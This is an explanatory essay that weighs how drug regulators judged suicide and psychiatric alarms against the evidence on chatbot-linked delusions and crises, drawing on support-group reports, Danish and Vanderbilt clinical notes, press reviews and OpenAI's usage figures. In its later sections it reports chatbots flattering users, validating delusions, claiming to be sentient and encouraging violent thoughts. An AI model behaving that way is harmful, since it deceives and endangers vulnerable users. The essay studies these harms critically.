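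The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, first checked the side-effect reports it receives from doctors, patients and companies. The head of its psychiatry division describes the result in a memo, Laughren (2006), *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*. The agency had a "very substantial number" of reports linking Prozac to suicidal thoughts or acts, but their timing clearly followed the Teicher paper and other publicity. This is *stimulated reporting*, a rise in reports caused by publicity or litigation rather than by more harm. Lilly pooled its own clinical trials and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or acts.

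In September 1991 an FDA advisory committee spent a day on the question, including several hours hearing from the public, mostly relatives of people who had died by suicide. A majority concluded that there was no clear evidence of increased risk in adults and recommended no change to the label. The FDA also refused a petition for a boxed warning, its most serious warning for a medicine, as The Pink Sheet's *FDA DENIES HRG’s PROZAC BOXED WARNING LABEL PETITION* reported.

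The FDA reached a different conclusion when it looked at children. By 2004 it had pooled 24 short trials in which more than 4,400 young patients took either an antidepressant or a placebo. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour during the first few months, against 2% of those on placebo. None died by suicide. Laughren calls this the first systematic demonstration of a causal link. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. The FDA announced a boxed warning in October 2004 and extended it to adults under 25 in 2007.

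Even with a proven risk, a doctor who blamed the drug for every such case would be right only about half the time, because the rate on placebo was half the rate on the drug.

Teicher and colleagues were right about the drug, but most of their patients were outside the age group at greatest risk. Five of the six were 30 or older, and the other was a 19-year-old student. When the FDA extended its analysis to adults, with 372 trials and almost 100,000 patients, the results suggested that the risk was greatest in the young and fell with age, and that treatment might even protect the elderly. The 1991 committee had considered adults, and its answer has largely held up for those past their mid-twenties, but it had no answer for younger patients. An average can also hide a few people who react badly, and Teicher and colleagues claimed only that the reaction affected "a small minority".

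Too few people died in the trials to show whether antidepressants cause deaths. Studies of health records gave erratic results. Laughren cites one study of severely depressed patients aged 6 to 18 in which the odds ratio for suicide was 15.6, with a confidence interval from 1.65 to infinity. In another, older people taking SSRIs such as fluoxetine had nearly five times the suicide risk of those on other antidepressants, but only in the first month. That is hard to reconcile with a protective effect in the elderly. One possible explanation is that doctors choose particular drugs for the patients they worry about most.

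The timing of a crisis can also mislead. *Suicide Attempts Among Patients Starting Depression Treatment With Medications or Psychotherapy* (2007) tracked suicide attempts before and after treatment began, and found the same pattern over time whether patients started a drug or a talking therapy. People seek help when they are at their worst, so crises cluster around the start of any treatment. If people begin confiding in a chatbot for the same reason, crises will cluster around the start of chatbot use too, even if the chatbot is harmless.

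### Did the warning do harm?

Some researchers think the boxed warning led to deaths by frightening doctors and families away from antidepressants, leaving depressed teenagers untreated. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs they judged good enough. Soumerai concluded that the warnings "may result in more harms than benefits", according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network.

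Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warning. They point out that placebo-controlled trials had found the risk, and they consider the evidence of unintended damage weak. *Young Australians* is equally critical of that evidence, particularly a well-known study that linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. That study was ecological, meaning it compared trends in whole populations, so it can't show whether the young people who died were the ones who had gone without a prescription.

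Population-wide trends may have misled people about antidepressants before. Laughren's memo mentions that the US suicide rate fell by 13.5% between 1985 and 1999 while antidepressant prescribing quadrupled, and that one model estimated that fluoxetine had saved about 33,600 lives. Laughren and the researchers both warned that such figures can't establish a cause. The better studies in Soumerai's review look for a sudden change at the date of the warning. Such a change is more convincing than two trends moving together, though other events on the same date could also explain it.

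The FDA mainly wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely after the warning, but Soumerai's team found only one study of whether they did. So there is good evidence that the warning was accurate but poor evidence about whether it helped. An accurate warning can still do harm if people respond by giving up a treatment they need.

The argument over antidepressants and suicide is still going on. On 15 October 2026 the UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new patient information for antidepressants after a review that involved patients, families and independent experts. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Antidepressants* (2026), the changes cover patients of all ages and include a card about the risk of suicidal behaviour. Marshall (2026) says in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* that pharmacies may stock the card before it reaches the packs.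 Six days after the announcement, Dawson and Pies (2026) argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the drugs protect adults overall and don't increase suicide deaths among the young. Both could be right, because a drug can lower the average risk and still make some patients suicidal in the first weeks, and those patients benefit from knowing what to look for.

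### A trial designed to answer the question

The FDA warned about varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, before good evidence about its psychiatric risks was available. After the drug went on sale in 2006, doctors and patients reported depression, agitation and suicidal thoughts, and in 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning. But giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood and irritability. Someone who became depressed two weeks into treatment had usually just stopped smoking as well, so no one could tell from a case report whether the drug or quitting was the cause.

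*Efficacy and safety of pharmacotherapies for smoking cessation in anxiety disorders* records that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked for the trial known as EAGLES. It ran from November 2011 to January 2015 at 140 centres in 16 countries. *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES* describes the design. Smokers with and without psychiatric diagnoses took varenicline, bupropion (an antidepressant that also helps smokers quit), a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and researchers followed them for 12 more. Neither the smokers nor their doctors knew which treatment each person was getting. All the smokers were trying to quit, so the placebo group showed how often psychiatric trouble occurs in people quitting without a drug.

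*Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that, among the 8,144 participants, those on varenicline had no significant increase in psychiatric problems, whether or not they had a psychiatric diagnosis. They were also the most likely to stop smoking. In 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning, which for seven years had discouraged people from taking the most effective of these treatments. Any smokers who avoided varenicline because of the warning and then failed to quit remained exposed to the harms of smoking.

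EAGLES has limits that matter for chatbots. According to *Factors associated with the efficacy of smoking cessation treatments*, the trial excluded anyone whose psychiatric illness had flared up in the previous six months or who seemed at imminent risk of self-harm. Excluding them was the ethical choice, but they were the people most likely to react badly. Each treatment group also had only about 2,030 people. If nobody in a group of 2,000 dies by suicide, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 670.

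The result also depended on what the researchers counted. Their main measure combined 16 kinds of psychiatric event and excluded mild ones. The Cochrane review *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* counted events of any severity and found that bupropion increased them, although more than 95% of the data came from EAGLES. Studies of a chatbot could disagree in the same way if one counted hospital admissions and another counted bad nights.

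### A warning without clear evidence

The FDA approved montelukast, a pill for asthma and hay fever, in 1998. Trials had found mostly mild and infrequent side effects, but after it went on sale patients reported aggression, depression, sleep problems and suicidal thoughts, according to *Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Diagnoses After Montelukast Initiation*. The FDA issued safety alerts in 2008 and 2009. It later studied the drug in Sentinel, its network for searching insurance claims and other health data, and found no clear increase in serious psychiatric events compared with inhaled steroids. In other research cited in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, several studies and a systematic review found no association, but other studies found an increased risk.

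In March 2020 the FDA added a boxed warning anyway. The agency's experts wanted to make prescribers more aware of the possible effects and to encourage monitoring. *Montelukast deprescribing in outpatient specialty clinics* reports that testimony from patients and their carers also influenced the decision, especially complaints that prescribers had not discussed the drug's risks and benefits with them. Although a parent's story is weak evidence that montelukast changed a child's mood, it is strong evidence that nobody told the parent to watch for a change. A warning can fix that even if the drug turns out not to affect mood.

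A needless warning also risked less harm for montelukast than for varenicline. Other hay fever treatments exist, so the FDA advised reserving montelukast for patients whom those had failed. For asthma, where an uncontrolled attack can kill, it left doctors to decide case by case. The FDA gave different advice on the same uncertain evidence because asthma patients had more to lose by going without the drug.

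Insurance claims also miss a lot because they record only diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, and a child who becomes aggressive at home may never get a diagnosis. In *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation* (2026), Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues, including FDA staff, instead examined what doctors had written in patients' notes, as the Vanderbilt researchers did for chatbots.

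### Reports that did not survive comparison

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and liraglutide (Saxenda) treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023, after an alert from Iceland's regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was examining about 150 reports of possible self-injury and suicidal thoughts among people taking them. By then, patients had used semaglutide and liraglutide for over 20 million patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking a drug for a year).

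Dividing the 150 reports by the patient-years of use gives less than one report per 100,000 patient-years, but this rate is very weak evidence about the drug's risk. If 1% of these patients had suicidal thoughts in a given year for unrelated reasons, there would have been 200,000 cases. People report only a tiny and unknown fraction of what happens to them, so the 150 reports are as consistent with a dangerous drug as with a harmless one. Dividing the known chatbot deaths by the number of users fails to measure risk for the same reason.

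The EMA's safety committee asked the manufacturers for more data and looked at two studies of electronic health records. It concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and did not change the product information, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024).

The American labels for the weight-loss versions already carried a warning, which the FDA had added when it approved them because of experience with older weight-loss medicines. When the FDA first looked at the GLP-1 trials, it found no link to suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression or psychosis (FDA, 2026).

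The FDA also used Sentinel to compare 1,161,983 people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 people starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes medicine. The comparison group mattered because people who start a diabetes drug differ from the general population in weight, health and contact with doctors, all of which could affect their risk of self-harm. They differ much less from people who start another diabetes drug. After adjusting for the remaining differences, it found no increase in intentional self-harm.

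On 13 January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. It approved the new labels for Wegovy and Saxenda on 25 February.

Some uncertainty remains. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death*, a study of 298,553 adults in Sweden and Denmark, found no increased risk of suicide but could not rule out a small increase. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* notes that the trials often excluded people at high psychiatric risk, as EAGLES did.

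A different alarm about the same drugs had the opposite outcome. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) announced that on 9 November 2026 the agency required a warning about a rare eye condition in which poor blood flow damages the optic nerve. The loss of vision can be permanent. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) puts the condition's normal incidence in people over 50 at 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 a year. If the normal rate is 5 per 100,000, five extra cases would double it, whereas five extra cases of suicidal thoughts per 100,000 people would go unnoticed because a 1% base rate already produces 1,000.

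### How often were the first reports right?

| Medicine | Signal | Later evidence | Decision | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine and other antidepressants | Six patients with new, violent suicidal thoughts (1990) | 24 trials in young people: suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% on a drug and 2% on placebo | No change in 1991; boxed warning in 2004, extended to under-25s in 2007 | No warning: families miss early danger signs. Needless alarm: depression goes untreated |
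| Varenicline | Reports of depression, agitation and suicidal thoughts | Trial of 8,144 smokers: no significant increase | Boxed warning in 2009, removed in 2016 | No warning: avoidable psychiatric crises. Needless alarm: people keep smoking |
| Montelukast | Reports of aggression, depression and suicidal thoughts | Mixed; no clear increase in the FDA's large observational study | Boxed warning in 2020 | No warning: families don't connect a change in mood with the drug. Needless alarm: some asthma is less well controlled |
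| GLP-1 drugs | About 150 reports of possible self-injury and suicidal thoughts (2023) | 91 trials and a cohort of 2.2 million: no increase | EU: no change. US: FDA asked for the warning's removal in January 2026 and approved it for Wegovy and Saxenda in February | No warning: avoidable self-harm. Needless alarm: diabetes or obesity goes untreated |

One of the four alarms identified a real harm, two were not supported by comparison studies, and the one about montelukast remains unresolved. These outcomes don't give a success rate for chatbot cases, because the four alarms are well-known examples rather than a random sample. Each finding of "no increase" also leaves open an increase too small to detect in the people studied.

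It would have been hard to tell in advance which alarm would prove correct. Teicher's patients were taking other drugs and had been ill for years, while the varenicline reports concerned a new drug that acts on the brain and a reaction that began soon after people took it. A doctor could have believed or dismissed either set of reports. Comparing people who took each drug with people who did not showed which alarm was right.

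Early reassurance was no more reliable than early alarm. In 1991, Lilly's pooled trials seemed to show that Teicher's alarm was unfounded, and researchers didn't find the risk in children until 13 years later. An average across all of a chatbot's users could likewise hide a danger that falls mainly on adolescents or on people prone to psychosis.

### What does not carry over to chatbots

Drug regulators could answer these questions because the law makes companies test medicines before selling them. To check for suicidal thoughts, the FDA could pool 24 paediatric antidepressant trials and 91 GLP-1 trials, most of which companies had run for other reasons. This is largely why answering the GLP-1 question took only two and a half years. OpenAI did not have to run a trial before it released ChatGPT, and no comparable set of chatbot trials exists.

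Chatbots are also harder to test against a placebo. A smoker can't tell a dummy pill from varenicline, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot without telling them which. This would show whether one version is safer than the other, but not whether both are worse than no chatbot.

Chatbot use also leaves no prescription record. The FDA could identify 2.2 million people who started a diabetes drug, and when each began, because insurers had paid for the pills and for any later hospital treatment. Insurers don't know who opened a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI knows how people use its product but doesn't routinely learn which users are hospitalized. A doctor may record a patient's chatbot use, but only if it comes up.

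Even a perfect record of chatbot use would not measure a dose. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* states that everyone assigned to varenicline in EAGLES was meant to take 1 mg twice a day. Ten hours with a chatbot could be spent on cover letters or on a digital version of a dead brother, and what the chatbot writes depends on what the user has written. Illness can also increase use. Doctors raised the fluoxetine dose for several of Teicher's patients while they deteriorated, so anyone who compared doses afterwards could have mistaken a response to the illness for its cause.

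Chatbots also change faster than medicines. Fluoxetine was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1990, so evidence could accumulate for 14 years and still apply. Ms. A's two episodes were only months apart but involved different models. EAGLES took more than three years, and a chatbot trial that long would probably report on a model that nobody uses any more. Models also differ so much in how they handle delusions that neither an alarm nor a reassurance about one can simply be applied to the next. Some harms may persist when models change, though, including the isolation that Laura Reiley suspects in her daughter's case.

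A boxed warning on a medicine is addressed largely to the prescriber, who can choose another drug, tell the family what to watch for and see the patient again in two weeks. A chatbot has no prescriber, so a warning on the screen reaches only the user, who may be alone late at night and already convinced that only the chatbot understands them.

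## What do the collected chatbot cases show?

Nobody keeps a list of people whom chatbots have harmed, so researchers have collected cases from places where people already describe them. The three main collections come from a support group, a Danish psychiatric service and the news, and together cover more than 200 people. They are not a representative sample of chatbot users, because each person was included only after someone filled in a form, wrote a clinical note or published an article. This affects almost every percentage researchers have calculated.

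### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project is a Canadian group that Futurism's *Reality Check* describes as a grassroots advocacy organisation. It runs a support group for people who had delusions or other crises while using chatbots, and for their families. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* reports that Etienne Brisson launched the project while a relative was in hospital after a breakdown. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the support group had around 200 members.

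From August 2025 to February 2026, the project collected reports of harm through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) screened the 237 responses and dropped 52 that were empty, duplicated or not detailed enough. That left 95 accounts by users and 90 by other people, mostly close relatives and partners.

Pairs of clinicians read each account and judged whether it described delusions, and a third rater settled their disagreements. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). Fifty of those 102 accounts also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people went into hospital and 31 lost a job. Four died by suicide, according to the people who reported their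 deaths. The researchers could not verify diagnoses, and they describe the study as "preliminary signal detection" rather than evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it.

The numbers are rough even for these 185 people. The two raters agreed about delusions in 71% of the accounts before the third rater became involved. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.52, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). The raters agreed completely on which accounts mentioned a death by suicide and fairly well on hospital admissions (0.74), but poorly on whether the person was having a first mental illness (0.35). The collection is therefore better evidence of events such as hospital admissions than of people's mental conditions.

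Users and their relatives also gave very different accounts.

| Share of accounts mentioning | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
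| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in delusional beliefs and insight. People in a delusional state may not recognise it, and relatives may be reporting the more severe cases. About one person in five went into hospital in each group, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Relatives may also have seldom seen the conversations, which would explain why hardly any said the chatbot had encouraged harm.

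The form probably explains some of the differences. The version for relatives asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from other people and whether they had said the AI was conscious, and direct questions tend to get more "yes" answers. That version did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the paper's overall figure of 32% with a previous mental illness is misleadingly low. Among users who reported for themselves, it was 55%. Readers who rely on the lower figure could overestimate how often chatbot delusions occur in people with no psychiatric history.

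Most of the other percentages are probably too low for this group too, because raters counted only what people mentioned. Sleep loss appears in 16% of the accounts, but someone who wrote three sentences about a divorce may have lost sleep without mentioning it.

Brisson is one of the paper's authors, but the clinicians at King's College London coded the accounts independently of his group. Two other authors have OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

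### Records from two psychiatric services

Unlike an online form, a search of medical records does not rely on patients to decide that a chatbot harmed them and find somewhere to report it. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric service. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of these terms generated with ChatGPT.

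Of more than ten million notes, 181 matched, concerning 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The problem was delusions in 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The rest had other problems, including mania and compulsive checking. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

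The same 38 patients can produce three very different percentages.

| Calculation | Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 53,974 | 0.07% | All patients of the service |
| 38 of 126 | 30% | Patients whose notes contained a search term |
| 38 of 70 | 54% | Patients with harmful or constructive use, if nobody was in both groups |

None of these figures is the risk of using a chatbot, because the researchers don't know how many of the patients used one or how many of those users it harmed. The 53,974 include patients who never used a chatbot and patients who did but never mentioned it. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, points out that doctors in this service did not routinely ask about chatbot use. Surveys can't supply the missing numbers either, because, as *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes, few have measured chatbot use among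 psychiatric patients.

The 126 patients are those whose chatbot use someone chose to record. The 54% depends even more on what gets recorded, because it compares harmful and helpful use, which clinicians may not record equally often. Suppose 10,000 of all the patients studied used a chatbot, which harmed 380 of them and helped 3,200, and that one in ten of the harms but only one in a hundred of the benefits reached the notes. Researchers would then find 38 harmed patients and 32 helped ones, as they did in Denmark. The records would understate the risk, because the true figure among users would be 3.8%, over 50 times the 0.07%. They would also exaggerate harm relative to benefit, because the harmed would make up only 11% of those affected, not 54%.

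The counts of 38 and 32 would also fit a much lower risk under other assumptions. Some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot, since the researchers judged only that harm was possible. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's announcement. He is probably right that many others went unrecorded, but the notes give no way to estimate how many.

Bergson and colleagues used similar methods at Vanderbilt to find the 28 patients described earlier. Their figure of 0.013% is much lower than the Danish 0.07%, but they counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. If the Danish study had counted only its 11 patients with delusions, its figure would have been 0.02%. The similarity between the two results may only mean that clinicians in Denmark and Tennessee are about equally likely to record such things.

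The count also depends on how a case is defined. The Vanderbilt researchers excluded another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose notes did not show that they had used a chatbot. A patient who believes that an AI is watching her, for example, may never have used one. Including these 28 patients would have doubled the count.

Dolan (2026) reported the Vanderbilt findings under the headline *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. However, the 0.013% figure counts patients as unharmed if their clinicians never asked about chatbots.

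### Thirty-six cases in 71 articles

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles in English or French about specific people whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. The 71 articles they kept, out of 214, covered 36 cases and appeared between September 2025 and January 2026.

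The researchers could code an outcome for 61 articles, and in 35 of them (57%) it was suicide. The abstract calls these 61 "cases", but the review had only 36 cases, so the percentage must be a share of articles. A death reported by ten newspapers therefore counts ten times as much as a hospital stay reported by one.

Counting articles instead of cases can greatly change the proportions. If two of ten cases were deaths with eight articles each, and the other eight were recoveries with one article each, deaths would account for 16 of the 24 articles, or 67%, but only 20% of the cases. How much this inflated the review's 57% depends on how many people the 35 articles were about. The discussion mentions "at least 3 cases" of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, so the number of people could be much smaller than 35.

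The same problem affects the comparison by age. A death was the outcome in 19 of 21 articles about minors and in 17 of 35 about adults. This doesn't show that a teenager in a crisis involving a chatbot is more likely to die than an adult, because a few widely covered cases could account for most of the 19 articles. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that two teenagers' suicides received especially wide coverage. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, had used ChatGPT. Both families allege that the chatbot contributed.

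Lawsuits help determine which cases journalists cover. Of the 45 articles that Chung and colleagues coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. In November 2025, midway through the period they reviewed, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI. A complaint gives a reporter named people, a sequence of events and often quotations from the chats. Someone who spent a week in hospital, recovered and went back to work is less likely to sue or to appear in a newspaper.

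The articles were also poor sources of clinical information. Only one relied mainly on police or medical records, and only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. More than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Other explanations may still have applied, but a psychiatrist would often have been unable to tell from the articles.

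Chung and colleagues recognise most of these limits, writing that they had no denominator and could not estimate incidence. Yet they conclude that severe outcomes linked to chatbots "appear rare", which is a claim about incidence. Newspapers would report few cases whether the harm was rare or common, because they do not cover every psychiatric admission.

### How people get into a collection

How cases are collected strongly affects which harms appear. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the coded news articles but in only four of the 185 Human Line accounts, or 2%. Minors were the subject of 30% of the articles and 7% of the accounts. Neither collection can show how often chatbot users die or how many of those harmed are children. But the differences suggest that people who learn about the subject from the news will picture harm that is more often fatal and more often affects minors than the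 harm reported to the support group.

Publicity also brings in new reports. Michigan Public describes how one man found the support group through a newspaper article. Some readers of such articles may correctly recognise that a chatbot harmed them months earlier, but others may blame a chatbot for an illness that had other causes. Reports prompted by publicity also complicated the FDA's review of Prozac. A rise in reports to the Human Line after a major news story would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous.

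Families do much of the reporting. Aarhus University says that Østergaard has received many inquiries since 2023 from chatbot users and "especially from their relatives". Relatives can report a death, and they may notice a delusion that the person cannot see. But a person who lives alone and has lost touch with their family may have nobody to report their case. This gap is serious because isolation is one of the most common features in the accounts, and if chatbots cause isolation, the people they isolate most may be the hardest to find.

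Clinicians have only recently started asking patients about chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the London case report from June 2026, recommended asking patients which models they use and how often. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide to such questions, appeared only in September 2026. Østergaard believes that greater awareness among staff explains part of the increase over time in the Danish notes. If more clinicians ask, recorded cases will rise even without an increase in harm.

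Asking patients about their chatbot use will not uncover everything. *The Parallel Consultation* reports that some patients tell their clinicians they use a chatbot but not what they have written to it. A clinician who notes "uses ChatGPT for company" could be describing a harmless habit or a delusion the patient has shared only with the chatbot.

The collections can also overlap. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people. Many came from the Human Line's support group, and some had already been the subject of widely read news stories. One person could therefore appear in the Human Line survey, a newspaper, a lawsuit and a study of chat logs, and readers could mistake that one case for four.

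In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) say they analysed 35 "reported instances" of psychotic symptoms linked to AI, but the 35 are really publications and can't be used to count people. Their table of cases includes Ms. A, but "Case 11" is the whole Danish study with its 38 patients, "Case 13" is the press review with its 36, and "Case 8" is a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students. Others are opinion pieces that describe no particular patient. "Case 5" appears to be the 56-year-old man from *The Wall Street Journal*, listed as a clinical report.

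### What can be learned without a denominator

A collection of cases can still show what kind of harm to look for, particularly when unrelated sources describe the same one. Delusions were the most common psychiatric problem in the Danish notes, and raters found them in more than half of the Human Line accounts. The Danish records ended in June 2025, before the Human Line's form opened or any of the articles in the press review appeared. The clinicians were writing ordinary notes, not contributing to a study of chatbots. The agreement is therefore better evidence than a hundred more reports to the same website, although some of the clinicians may have known of Østergaard's hypothesis.

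Moore and colleagues used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs, and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In 21%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

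These patterns suggest how a conversation might do harm, but the study had no logs from ordinary users for comparison. It also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so delusions were bound to appear in all 19 cases. If a chatbot flatters everyone in 80% of its messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Researchers could test this by labelling the logs of similar people who stayed well, even without knowing the total number of users.

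Among the Human Line accounts with delusions, 58 included grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, and 35 included persecutory ones. Across all the accounts, most of the difference comes from relatives, who described grandiose beliefs in 41 cases and persecutory ones in 23, while users described them in 19 and 17. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the excess of grandiose beliefs might reflect sycophancy, since a chatbot that praises every idea could persuade someone that theirs will change the world. But relatives may also notice a plan to save humanity more easily than a private fear.

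The Vanderbilt study offers a more promising lead because it compared groups of patients within the same records. Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned only neutral use, such as looking up recipes. People in the early stages of psychosis may be less able to recognise that a chatbot is confirming a delusion. Or clinicians may look harder for a trigger in a first episode, and so be more likely to blame the chatbot.

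A first episode also doesn't mean the patient was previously well. Of the 28, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. They based those judgments on clinical notes and used a rating system that has not been clinically validated. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, also finds that in the published cases it is often unclear whether an illness was new, had already existed undiagnosed or was a psychotic episode at all.

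Counts by product do not show whether ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors. It features in 68% of the Human Line accounts and 72% of the news articles, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. Researchers would need to know its share of the kind of use that leads to trouble, such as long conversations late at night. The Danish search does not allow a comparison, because ChatGPT was the only product named in the search terms.

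### Why do so many cases date from mid-2025?

Only 86 of the 185 Human Line accounts include the month the harm began, and these dates cluster between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point to two changes to ChatGPT at the start of that period. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also introduced cross-chat memory, which lets the program draw on a user's earlier conversations. Both changes could plausibly make delusions worse, because a sycophantic chatbot may endorse a false belief and memory can carry that belief into a new chat.

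The Human Line's form could have produced much the same cluster by itself. It opened on 7 August 2025, and the median duration of symptoms, among people who reported it, was four months. A typical case reported in the first week would therefore have begun in early April. People who became ill in 2023 had less reason to connect their illness with a chatbot, because few people had heard of such cases. Those who became ill in January 2026 had only a few weeks to recognise the problem and find the form before collection ended. The researchers acknowledge that the number of chatbot users was also growing. Even if the risk to each user had stayed the same, reported cases would probably have clustered around the middle of 2025.

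GPT-4o's role in the Vanderbilt cases is also uncertain. Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the notes after OpenAI released the model in May 2024. But that period makes up about 23 of the study's 40 months, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there, and growing use and awareness would have added more. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and a date after GPT-4o's release does not show that the patient used it. It would help to know when clinicians wrote the notes about neutral use. If those notes cluster in the same months, the likelier explanation is that more patients were using chatbots or more clinicians were writing about them.

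The timing of new cases could also help show whether the update or the memory feature caused more harm. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days but kept the memory feature. If the update caused most of the harm, new cases should have declined fairly soon after April, allowing for delusions that took weeks to develop, whereas they should have continued if memory was the main cause. Eighty-six remembered dates are too few and too uncertain to distinguish between these explanations, but comparing monthly counts from health records with the dates of product changes might do so.

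## What do company usage figures count?

Companies that run chatbots have a record of all their users and what those users write, which no collection of cases includes. A company can search the conversations for signs of crisis and divide the number it finds by the known total. But the text alone doesn't show the company what happened to the people who wrote it.

### OpenAI's three estimates

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement estimated the percentages of users and messages that show three kinds of mental health warning signs in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* converted the percentages into numbers of people and messages, using OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion messages a week.

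| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The 1.2 million figure therefore leaves out people who wrote about suicidal thoughts but gave no explicit sign of planning or intent. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* reported that 1.2 million users talk to ChatGPT about "suicidal ideation", a broader category that probably includes more people.

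Gizmodo added the three rows and got nearly three million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* likewise referred to "millions of people" with signs of emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. But OpenAI had warned in a footnote that some users appear in more than one category. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, the three rows would contain only 1.2 million different people.

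These figures count signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI wrote of "possible signs" of psychosis or mania, and its definitions also cover milder signals such as isolated delusions. A message about a secret plot may come from someone who is psychotic, someone writing a thriller, or someone who wants advice about a brother who believes he is the target of one.

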